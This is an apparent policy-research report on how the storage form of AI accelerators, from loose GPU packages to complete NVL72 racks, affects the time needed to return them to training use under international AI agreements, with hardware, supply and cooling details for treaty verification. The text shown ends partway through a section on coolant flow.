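# How the Storage Form of AI Accelerators Affects the Time Needed to Return Them to Use

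## Why the reassembly time of stored accelerators matters

An AI accelerator is a processor that can do thousands of multiplications at once. It is built for neural networks, whose arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job, and policy papers usually call all of them AI chips. Because these chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same rated speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

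Training a large model takes a certain total of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations. If a run needs C operations, and a cluster has N accelerators, each with a rated speed of R operations a second and a fraction u of that speed going into useful work, the run lasts

T = C / (N × R × u).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that H100s work in 8-bit precision at half their rated speed. At that speed, one H100 would need 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen would need two years. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters and larger runs.

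| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |

Frontier developers therefore work with tens of thousands of accelerators or more. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's 2023 model), or tens of thousands of H100-equivalents per run.

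Stored accelerators also have to be linked before they can work as a cluster. During training, each one handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and they must exchange results after each step before the next can begin. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model, so slow cables alone would keep a cluster from training efficiently.

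### Proposals to limit, gather or switch off accelerators

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

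To make the ban verifiable, each party would move every group of accelerators above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities within 120 days. It would also provide a register of locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects, and update it every 90 days. A single NVL72 rack, Nvidia's liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 GPUs that work as one unit, exceeds the threshold, as do three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building. The appendix on timing sets out a slower schedule than the treaty text. Monitors would reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest could take two years.

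Several clauses concern storage. Broken, surplus and decommissioned accelerators count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The coalition's council may cap yearly production, expressly to prevent any party from building a stockpile that would help it reach superintelligence sooner after withdrawing. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of accelerators is doing, the owner must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off.

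The power-off rule could cover a great many accelerators for a long time. Remote monitoring would need tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for developing them. Until then, they see a choice between monitoring accelerators continuously on site and switching them off. The rule only restricts operation, so an accelerator could comply while still cabled up in a working data hall or while sitting on a pallet with its server in another town. The one on the pallet would take much longer to return to a training run.

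Other proposals have looser limits and fewer rules about where accelerators may be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only the Scher draft provides for gathering accelerators into monitored facilities. Four include a remote kill switch, and two cap production. Of the four with a numerical ceiling on training, one sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The two with the highest ceiling also limit the speed of a cluster, one to 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other to 10²⁰, or very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. As Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

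All of these plans leave accelerators in existence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own plan, a country that broke the agreement might reach its goal before anyone could stop it. If the parties instead destroyed the accelerators and dismantled the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the accelerators because people would otherwise lose the use of existing AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to cover the risk. This is reasonable only if there is enough time to stop a country between the first sign of a violation and the forbidden training run.

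Stored accelerators are harder to detect than running ones because they draw no power and give off no heat, the signs by which utility records and satellites can reveal a data centre. For related reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that verifiers track accelerators and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. They add that advances in distributed training may let several sites work as one, in which case a hidden stockpile would not need a single large building.

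### Breakout time and reassembly time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to go from apparent compliance with a limit to the capability the limit forbids. Scher and colleagues use the term for a longer period, from a group's first attempt at superintelligence until it succeeds. The narrower meaning is easier to work with because a limit on training is a number, so one can calculate when a training run would exceed it.

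Reassembly time is the part of breakout time between a party's decision to use its stored accelerators and the start of a training run on them at the intended scale. It does not end when the first server boots, or when a trial run starts on a tenth of the accelerators if the plan is to use all of them.

Reassembly time does not include work done before the decision to return the accelerators to use. Suppose two parties have identical stockpiles, but one has spent the previous two years building a ready hall (a finished data hall with working power and cooling but no accelerators) and the other owns an empty field. Their reassembly times could differ by many months. Anyone who gives a reassembly time should also give the state of the building on the day of the decision.

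Breakout time is roughly reassembly time, plus training time, plus the time for any work the trained model still needs. Reassembly time matters more when the limit on training is lower. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the training run takes under three hours, so almost all of the warning has to come from reassembly. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the run takes 117 days, and a reassembly time of 30 days would make up about a fifth of the total.

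*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws from an agreement. The recommendation considers a state outside the agreement that has enough accelerators for a training run at the limit but is only starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months. The four-month figure comes from the fastest build of a frontier facility so far, which took about that long, and most builders would take longer. Because it is a construction time, it can't be used to estimate how soon a state that already has a hall ready could start the run.

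The value of a few weeks' delay depends on how quickly others can respond. Gan models a pause during which both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a secret breakout takes less time the later it starts. In the worked example, the lagging country would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. Once the breakout time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact figures should not guide planning, but the breakout time after two years is only about five weeks below that threshold. If the lagging country's accelerators were in storage and took five weeks to reassemble, the delay would roughly close that gap, provided the other side could detect the reassembly while it was under way.

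### How many accelerators are unaccounted for

Public counts set only a loose upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese buyers as a group account for 1.12 million, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder, which would leave something like a million, though they base that figure on judgement rather than a count.

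The figures above are labeled "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total and that Chinese companies hold just over 5%, which matches those figures. The number of physical devices will be different.

The data run to the end of 2025, when five American companies held 71% of the total by Epoch AI's estimate. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated both the "Other" category and the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. If the 20.2 million figure predates that correction, the 3.36 million figure falls to about 2.4 million.

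Accelerators can be untraced without being hidden. According to Epoch AI, the "Other" owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, as well as government-backed national projects, firms that buy their own machines, and research laboratories. Many operate openly. An outside group working from earnings reports and press coverage cannot assign every purchase to a buyer, but an inspector with the sales records often could.

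Some accelerators are also in storage simply because they have not yet been put into use. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the hardware can take weeks or months to go into operation after it reaches its final owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not explicitly deduct retired accelerators, so some of the accelerators in its total may already be scrap.

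Other errors run in the opposite direction. Knowing who owns an accelerator does not establish where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million. The count also excludes unsold stock held by Nvidia and other vendors.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock. One case behind it is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. It is unclear where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Most smuggled accelerators are probably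 running in data centres, since buyers who pay up to double the normal price have little reason to leave them in storage. If an agreement made running them riskier, those buyers might store them instead.

### How heat leaves a liquid-cooled accelerator

Nearly all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the building's equipment add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt for each. Air can remove this heat when the machines are far enough apart, but it cannot easily do so fast enough in a dense rack, so engineers use liquid cooling. For the same rise in temperature, water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air.

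The heat first passes from the chip into a cold plate, a metal block with internal channels that is in firm contact with the chip. Coolant flows through the channels, warms up and leaves through a hose. It belongs to the rack coolant loop, which engineers also call the technology cooling system, a closed circuit of treated coolant that runs through the racks and their cold plates. The flow a rack needs follows from a short equation:

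heat removed per second = mass of coolant per second × specific heat × rise in temperature.

Water has to flow at about 1.4 litres a minute to remove one kilowatt of heat while warming by 10 °C. A rack that puts 100 kilowatts into its coolant needs about 140 litres a minute.

The warm coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, controls and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, thin metal plates separate the coolant from the building's water but let heat through. Keeping the liquids apart matters because the building's water may carry dirt that would block the narrow channels in a cold plate. Some CDUs use no building water and instead blow the heat into the room, where the air conditioning has to remove it.

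The facility water loop carries the heat from the CDU to equipment outside or on the roof. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over coils full of warm water, and a cooling tower evaporates some of the water. Heat flows on its own only from something warmer to something cooler, so on hot days, or where the racks need cold water, the operator also needs a chiller, a refrigeration machine that pumps heat from the cooler side to the warmer one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, while vendors' designs for one megawatt use air-cooled chillers.

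If any part of this cooling path is missing, the accelerators slow down or shut off to prevent overheating. Cold plates usually travel with the server or rack, but a CDU may sit inside the rack, at the end of a row or in a plant room. The facility water loop and outdoor equipment are part of the building, so they do not go into storage with the accelerators.

Storage form affects only some of the steps in returning accelerators to use. A party with loose modules has to find boards, servers and cables that a party with complete racks already owns, but both need a building with enough electricity. To estimate reassembly time, an assessor therefore has to determine how long each step between the decision to reassemble and the training run takes, and whether it depends on the storage form.

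## Identifying the storage form and listing the missing parts

Server makers number the levels of assembly from 1 to 12, and the same numbers can describe how complete a stored accelerator is. *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, by Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues, defines the levels for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. Levels 1 to 5 cover the metal case, its wiring and its power parts. At level 6 the case has a motherboard. Between levels 6 and 9 the builder adds processors, memory, disks and expansion cards and, in a liquid-cooled machine, the cold plates with their hoses and connectors. A level 10 machine can power on and boot an operating system. At level 11 several such machines are in a rack with their network switches connected. A level 12 rack also has the owner's software and is ready to go into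 a data hall.

The scale starts from an empty case, so a GPU on its own has no level. Companies also use the numbers differently. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) applies level 6 to making the circuit board, before it is in a case. An inventory that lists hardware as "level 6" therefore also needs a parts list.

The list of missing parts may include cold plates, depending on the accelerator's generation. According to Chu and colleagues, factories fitted cold plates to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (sold from late 2024) at level 10, but attach them to the boards of its successor, Rubin, at level 6. A stored Rubin board therefore probably has its cold plate, while a stored Blackwell board may not. Whoever fits the missing cold plates has to tighten them to the manufacturer's specified torque and, as Gonzalez and colleagues recommend, test the assembly for leaks with gas before adding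 liquid.

### What a "loose chip" can be

A packaged GPU, the part that leaves the chip-packaging plant, consists of silicon dies and stacks of memory on a small base with solder points underneath. It cannot run without a circuit board, partly because it works at about one volt. At that voltage a 1,000-watt model draws roughly 1,000 amps, and the regulators that produce this current have to sit right beside it. Returning packaged GPUs to use therefore takes matching boards and a factory line that can solder such large parts. Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn, two Taiwanese manufacturers, as the main firms that do this work for Blackwell and Rubin.

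A socketed module is a packaged GPU that a factory has soldered to a small board with regulators and connectors. Nvidia calls this format SXM. Technicians can plug the module into a larger board and screw it down without soldering, but the larger board must be of the right generation, and the module needs a heat sink or cold plate. Nvidia is in practice the only source of the larger boards, because they carry its switch chips.

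Some GPUs are never made into modules. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) describes the GB200, the Blackwell version for large racks, as having two GPUs and a Grace CPU (Nvidia's general-purpose processor) on one circuit board. The smallest piece a technician can easily remove is the whole board. A report of "loose GB200 chips" could therefore mean GPUs that have never been on a board, or finished boards that are much closer to use.

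Plug-in cards are the easiest of the loose forms to return to use. A card has its own regulators and usually its own heat sink, and it fits a standard PCIe expansion slot, so many ordinary servers can run it if they have enough power and airflow. However, cards exchange data more slowly than modules on a shared board. A fifth-generation slot moves about 64 gigabytes a second each way, while a B200 module on an eight-GPU board can exchange 900 gigabytes a second each way with the others over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Bridges can join two or four cards of some models, but a large cluster of cards still relies mostly on slower links.

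### The eight-GPU board and the server around it

The eight-GPU board, which Nvidia sells as the HGX baseboard, carries eight GPU modules and the NVLink switches that connect them. Patel and colleagues count four switch chips on the Hopper generation's board (the H100 and H200), and the B200 board has two. Because the GPUs and switches share a board, the fastest network in the system stays intact when the board is stored.

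The board still lacks a computer to run it. Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, the DGX B200, shows roughly which parts are missing. Nvidia lists two 56-core Intel processors, 2 terabytes of memory in 32 sticks, ten solid-state drives, eight network cards for traffic between GPUs, two more for storage and management, and six power supplies. These parts and the fans fit in a case 44 centimetres high. Apart from the network cards, most are ordinary server parts that several companies make.

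However, the case, motherboard and cooling have to match the board. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists an air-cooled and a liquid-cooled version of the B200 board, each of which fits only one of Lenovo's server models. The air-cooled version fits only the B200 edition of its model, not the earlier edition. Spare B200 boards and empty H100 servers therefore might not combine into working machines.

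The missing parts also vary by generation. In the DGX B300, the successor to the B200 server, Nvidia moved the network cards into the same tray as the GPUs, so a GPU tray from that server includes the network cards, while a B200 board does not.

Many companies can supply the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the other servers. These firms routinely hold boards, so loose boards at an assembler are unremarkable. Many loose boards at a cloud company would be harder to explain, since it can't use them without servers.

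A complete eight-GPU server is a level 10 machine. The DGX B200, for example, runs on 200–240 volt alternating current, is air-cooled, comes with its software installed and can boot with three of its six power supplies working. It ships with power cords but without network cables. The other missing parts are all outside the case, namely rack space, electricity, shared storage and the network that joins servers into a cluster.

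That network is a large item in its own right, and every storage form lacks it. Chu and colleagues give a formula for the largest number of GPUs that a network can connect, if each switch has k ports and the switches form L layers:

maximum GPUs = 2 × (k / 2)^L.

With 64-port switches, a common size in H100 clusters, two layers can connect 2,048 GPUs and three can connect 65,536. A full three-layer network needs 5,120 switches and almost 200,000 cables. Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco all make suitable switch chips, so a buyer has more choice than with NVLink. An inventory that lists only accelerators and servers would miss the switches and cables, and a stockpile without them is not close to ready for a training run.

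### Inside an NVL72 rack

In an eight-GPU server, NVLink stays on one board, but the NVL72 extends it across a whole rack, so many parts of the rack are also parts of the computer. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) shows a cabinet about 2.2 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide. Nine switch trays sit between ten compute trays above and eight below. Each tray is one rack unit high, about 4.4 centimetres.

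Every compute tray has four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, so the rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, part of the manual for its DGX GB200 system, each tray also has its own boot drive, four data drives, four network cards for the cluster and two for storage and management. The GPUs and CPUs are liquid-cooled, while fans cool the drives and network cards.

Each switch tray contains two NVLink switch chips. Each chip has 72 ports, one for every GPU in the rack, so data can go from any GPU to any other through a single chip. In theory, a rack missing one switch tray would therefore lose about a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth without cutting off any GPU.

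Four upright cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays. According to Patel and colleagues, each GPU sends 7,200 gigabits a second and receives the same amount, and one cable (a pair of wires) carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction. Each GPU therefore uses 36 cables to send and 36 to receive, so the rack's 72 GPUs use 5,184. Optical links would have added almost 20 kilowatts to the rack's power draw and, by Patel and colleagues' estimate, $550,000 in transceivers.

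A vertical copper bar, the busbar, distributes electricity to the trays. Eight power shelves feed it with direct current at about 50 volts. Each shelf has six 5.5-kilowatt power supplies, for a total of 33 kilowatts. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so four shelves can carry the full load and the other four are a reserve. A rack that has lost half its shelves in storage could still run, though it could stop if one more failed.

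Nvidia specified a busbar for 1,400 amps, twice the previous standard. A 120-kilowatt load at 50 volts draws 2,400 amps. The 1,400-amp rating is probably enough because power shelves sit both above and below the trays, so no part of the bar carries the whole current.

Two manifolds, which are vertical pipes with many outlets, carry coolant to and from the trays. When a technician slides a tray in, it connects at the back to the manifolds, the busbar and the cable cartridges at once, without anyone reaching behind the rack. These blind-mate connectors need precise alignment and a strong frame, so an ordinary server rack of the same width is not a substitute. By Nvidia's figures, the connections in a full rack exert 6,000 pounds of force (about 2.7 tonnes), and the frame has more than 100 pounds of extra steel to withstand it.

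The parts specific to the NVL72 are therefore the switch trays, the cable cartridges, the manifolds, the deep busbar and the reinforced frame. Some are harder to obtain than others. Nvidia gave the rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project in 2024, and Nvidia names more than 40 suppliers of power, cooling and mechanical equipment that build for Blackwell. A metalworking firm could make a frame from those designs. For the cartridges, Nvidia released the outer dimensions and mounting positions, which is not enough to manufacture them. Patel and colleagues name Amphenol, an American connector maker, as the main initial source of the cable system and count three sources in total. The chips in the switch trays come only from Nvidia.

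Spare trays from another owner may not be compatible with the rest of a stockpile. Chu and colleagues report that large cloud companies redesign much of the front half of the GB300 tray, including its network cards, power board and management module. The GB300 is an upgraded GB200 for the same type of rack. Trays from two companies can have the same GPUs but need different cables and software.

Another version, the NVL36x2, spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks for buildings that cannot power or cool a full NVL72. It needs twice as many switch chips and 162 cables between the racks. Patel and colleagues expected most early customers to choose it, but Epoch AI's later review of sales found the single-rack version "overwhelmingly popular". If an assessor finds only one rack of a pair, it is a 36-GPU machine until the other rack and the cables are found.

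### Whether a tray can work outside its rack

An NVL72 compute tray is a complete computer in most respects, with its own processors, memory, disks and network cards. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* counts each of the rack's 18 trays as a separate compute node. But the tray has no power supply that accepts mains electricity, and it cannot cool its GPUs without coolant from outside.

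Power and cooling are fairly easy to provide. In the factory procedure that Gonzalez and colleagues describe for liquid-cooled servers, the builder fills a finished level 10 machine with coolant, puts it in a test rack, runs its processors at full load and then removes it. An operator could test stored trays the same way with a 50-volt supply, a suitable manifold and a pump. The operator would also have to configure the GPUs to start without the programs that manage NVLink, because those run on the switch trays.

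The greater loss is in communication between GPUs. All 72 of a GPU's NVLink pairs lead to the back of the tray, which leaves none for a direct link to the GPU beside it. Without the cartridges and switch trays, two GPUs on the same board can exchange data through their shared CPU, and Norton's diagram gives about 150 gigabytes a second for the link between the tray's two CPUs. Traffic to other trays has to use the network cards, at 50 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction. NVLink in a complete rack provides 900. (Nvidia advertises a 36-fold advantage over such a network, but it counts both directions for NVLink and only one for the network. The like-for-like figure is 18.)

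How much this slows training depends on how the developer divides the model. If several GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to exchange results at every layer, and slow links leave them idle much of the time. They exchange much less if each GPU or tray holds several whole layers, or a complete copy of a smaller model. Nvidia credits the larger and faster NVLink group with up to four times faster training of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. Its newer GPUs are also individually faster, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much slower training would be on separate trays.

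Suppose, for illustration, that trays outside their racks trained at a quarter of normal efficiency. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 11 hours instead of 2.8, and a run of 10²⁷ would take about 470 days instead of 117. If the limit on training is low, an assessor should not treat the absence of racks as much of a barrier, because a party could accept the inefficiency and finish within a day. A party training up to a high limit would have good reason to wait for the missing cartridges and switches.

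### The missing parts side by side

The table compares the forms for a stock of 72 GPUs. It leaves out the cluster network, shared storage and a building with power and cooling because every form lacks them. Entries for the plug-in card assume servers with eight slots.

| Storage form | Assembly level | Units for 72 GPUs | What is missing | Hardest part to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged GPU | None | 72 packages | Circuit board, regulators, cooling, the rest of the server | Matching boards and a factory line to solder them |
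| Socketed module | None | 72 modules | 9 eight-GPU boards, heat sinks or cold plates, 9 host servers | Eight-GPU board with its NVLink switches |
| Plug-in card | None | 72 cards | 9 host servers | Usually nothing scarce |
| Eight-GPU board | Parts for levels 6–9 | 9 boards | CPUs, memory, drives, power supplies, case, cooling and, in some models, network cards | Case and motherboard that fit the board |
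| Eight-GPU server | 10 | 9 servers | Racks and network cables | Usually nothing scarce |
| GB200 board | 6, as board makers use the term | 36 boards | 18 tray cases with power boards, drives and cabling, perhaps cold plates, the rest of the rack | Cable cartridges and switch trays |
| NVL72 compute tray | 10 | 18 trays | Power shelves, busbar, manifolds, frame, 9 switch trays, 4 cable cartridges | Cable cartridges and switch trays |
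| NVL72 rack | 11 | 1 rack | The owner's software | Nothing, if the rack is complete |
| NVL72 rack with software | 12 | 1 rack | Nothing inside the rack | Nothing |

Some forms lower in the table are missing more material than forms above them. A plug-in card is a loose part but may need only a common server, while an NVL72 tray is a level 10 machine that needs rare parts to reach full speed. The assembly level is a good first description of a stockpile, but a count of the scarcest missing part is a better guide to the delay. A party with 1,000 sets of compute trays and 200 sets of cartridges can complete only 200 racks.

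### Which forms are common

Nvidia's older accelerators are mostly in eight-GPU servers, and its newer ones are mostly in racks. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's totals of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China through October 2025. The Hopper GPUs predate the NVL72 rack, and owners will retire them first, so retired stock over the next few years should be mostly eight-GPU servers.

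The share of Blackwell GPUs that went into racks in 2025 is uncertain. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of 27,300 GB200 and GB300 racks for the year. Those racks would hold 1.97 million GPUs, about two thirds of the 3 million. But Morgan Stanley put November's output at 5,500 racks. If December's was similar, the racks shipped through October held only about 1.2 million GPUs, or 40% of the total. Nvidia, however, had said that its largest customers were installing almost 1,000 racks a week by April, which implies far more racks than Morgan Stanley estimated.

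The lag between a recorded sale and a finished rack probably explains part of the gap. If so, hundreds of thousands of GPUs could have been in factories as boards and trays at the end of October, and a declaration that covers only data centres would omit them.

The share in racks was higher in 2026. MarketBeat reports that, according to Nvidia's finance chief, Grace Blackwell systems, which are mainly NVL72 racks, brought in about two thirds of data-centre revenue in the quarter reported in February. Morgan Stanley forecast 70,000 to 80,000 racks for the year, enough for 5.0 to 5.8 million GPUs. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year, Rubin 22% and Hopper 7%. Blackwell and Rubin also come in eight-GPU servers, so the rack share must be below their combined 93%.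 A reasonable working estimate is that between two thirds and four fifths of Nvidia's 2026 accelerators are in racks.

TrendForce (2026) expected the GB300 to account for nearly 80% of rack shipments in 2026, after it replaced the GB200 as the main model late in 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) puts the five largest North American cloud companies' share of rack purchases at about 60% in 2026, down from 70% the year before. These companies keep spare parts and have staff who know the hardware, so their stored racks would return to use sooner than identical racks in a smaller company's warehouse.

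### Vera Rubin and the racks of other makers

Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, is already common enough to matter in an inventory. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was a little under a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

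The Rubin rack has the same number of trays, processors and rear cables as the GB200 rack, with 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays, 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Most of what surrounds the trays has changed. Chu and colleagues describe four 110-kilowatt power shelves instead of eight 33-kilowatt ones, a rack that draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, and a busbar for more than 5,000 amps that needs liquid cooling. The switch trays have four chips each instead of two. Parts from a stock of GB200 racks would therefore be little help to someone with Rubin trays and no racks.

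Rubin trays are simpler to assemble. Nvidia replaced the cables inside the tray with a central circuit board that the other modules plug into, and its chief executive said that this cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes per tray. Chu and colleagues list only three manufacturers with automated lines for the work, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, but they expect smaller firms to manage it by hand. Storing the hardware as boards and modules therefore adds less delay for a Rubin owner than for a GB200 owner. However, a Rubin tray outside its rack depends even more on coolant, because it has no fans and its drives and network cards need cold plates, as its processors do.

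AMD's Helios is a wider rack, and AMD leaves more of the purchasing to others. AMD supplies the GPUs and boards, but the company that assembles the rack buys some of the compute trays' memory separately. A stock of AMD boards could therefore lack that memory, which is a standard product but was expensive and in heavy demand in 2026.

Google was building rack-scale systems before Nvidia. Its recent TPU racks hold 64 chips in trays of four, and each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so the rack has no switch trays that could go missing. Copper cables connect the chips inside the rack, and fibres run from the edges of the grid to optical circuit switches. These switches use mirrors to steer light between fibres and can join 144 racks into a group of 9,216 TPUv7 chips. A single stored rack can work as a 64-chip machine, but a large group needs the fibres, the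 optical switches and Google's software to control them. Until recently Google kept all its TPUs for its own data centres and cloud customers. Epoch AI expected the first TPUs sold directly to other companies, including Anthropic, to arrive in 2026. Outside owners have few sources of missing parts other than Google and its partner Broadcom.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads one system over 16 racks. Twelve of them hold 32 Ascend 910C chips each, and the other four contain only switches. The chips sit in servers of eight, each with its own CPUs and a first layer of switches, so a server can do useful work alone. To act as one 384-chip machine, the servers need the four switch racks and nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, the small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light. The transceivers are closer to standard goods than Nvidia's cable cartridges, but there are many more of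 them to count. A warehouse with all twelve compute racks could still lack the whole second layer of the network.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei announced in September 2025 for release in late 2026, takes the same approach much further. It has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 128 compute cabinets and another 32 cabinets for the connections between them. An inspector who treated each cabinet as a complete machine, as with the NVL72, would misjudge the system, because the 32 connection cabinets contain no accelerators and the system cannot reach its full size without them.

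## Finding a building with enough power and cooling

Once a party has all the missing parts, it needs a building that can power and cool the accelerators. Their storage form mainly affects how much heat each rack produces, and therefore which buildings can house them without new cooling equipment. It has little effect on the total electricity they need or the total heat they produce.

### The same heat in one rack or five

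One NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts according to Nvidia (2025), while Supermicro gives 125 to 135 kilowatts for its version. Nine eight-GPU B200 servers, which also hold 72 GPUs, draw at most 128.7 kilowatts based on Nvidia's maximum of 14.3 kilowatts per server. This is within the range for the rack.

The servers take up more room. In its reference design for a B200 cluster, Nvidia (2025) puts two servers in a rack, so nine of them fill four and a half racks. The owner can also put just one in each rack. A typical data-centre rack uses around 20 kilowatts, as Tom's Hardware reports, which is enough for one B200 server with some to spare.

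The two forms also release heat differently. According to QCT (2025), a Taiwanese server maker, the NVL72 needs 115 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 17 kilowatts of air cooling, while an air-cooled server releases all its heat into the room.

| | One NVL72 rack | Nine B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 120–135 kW | Up to 129 kW |
| Racks | 1 | 5 |
| Heat from a full rack | 120–135 kW | About 29 kW |
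| Heat into coolant | About 115 kW | None |
| Heat into the room's air | About 17 kW | Up to 129 kW |
| Weight | About 1.4 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes, without the racks |

Air cannot practically remove 120 kilowatts of heat from one rack because the airflow needed is too high. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb of 165 to 170 cubic feet of air a minute for each kilowatt, which is more than 9 cubic metres a second for 120 kilowatts. The front of an NVL72 has an area of about 1.3 square metres, so even if the whole front were open, the air would enter at about 7 metres a second (25 kilometres an hour) and speed up between the parts inside. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so doubling the airflow through the same machine takes eight times the power.

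Air cooling also needs tall heat sinks. The B200 server is ten rack units high and holds eight GPUs, while an NVL72 tray fits four GPUs into one unit. A radiator in the rack's rear door helps, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put its capacity at 30 to 40 kilowatts, or somewhat over 50 with extra fans. Nvidia's densest reference design for eight-GPU servers is close to that limit, with four B300 servers in a rack that draws about 56 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

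NVL72 trays would still need coolant for their cold plates even if they were spread over several racks. Owners of loose eight-GPU boards have more choice. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* describes the B200 board as suitable for air or liquid cooling, so an owner who still has to buy host servers can choose them to suit the building. But switching a board from one cooling method to the other would mean replacing its heat sinks or cold plates.

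### How much coolant a rack needs

Water has a specific heat of 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so removing 120 kilowatts from one rack with a 10-degree rise takes 120 / (4.18 × 10), or 2.9 kilograms a second, which is 172 litres a minute. Rack coolant is usually about a quarter propylene glycol and carries around 5% less heat per litre than water, so the flow is about 180 litres a minute. This is 3 litres a second, compared with more than 9,000 litres a second for air. CoolIT Systems' *AHx240 CDU* specifies 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt, which also gives 180 litres a minute for the rack.

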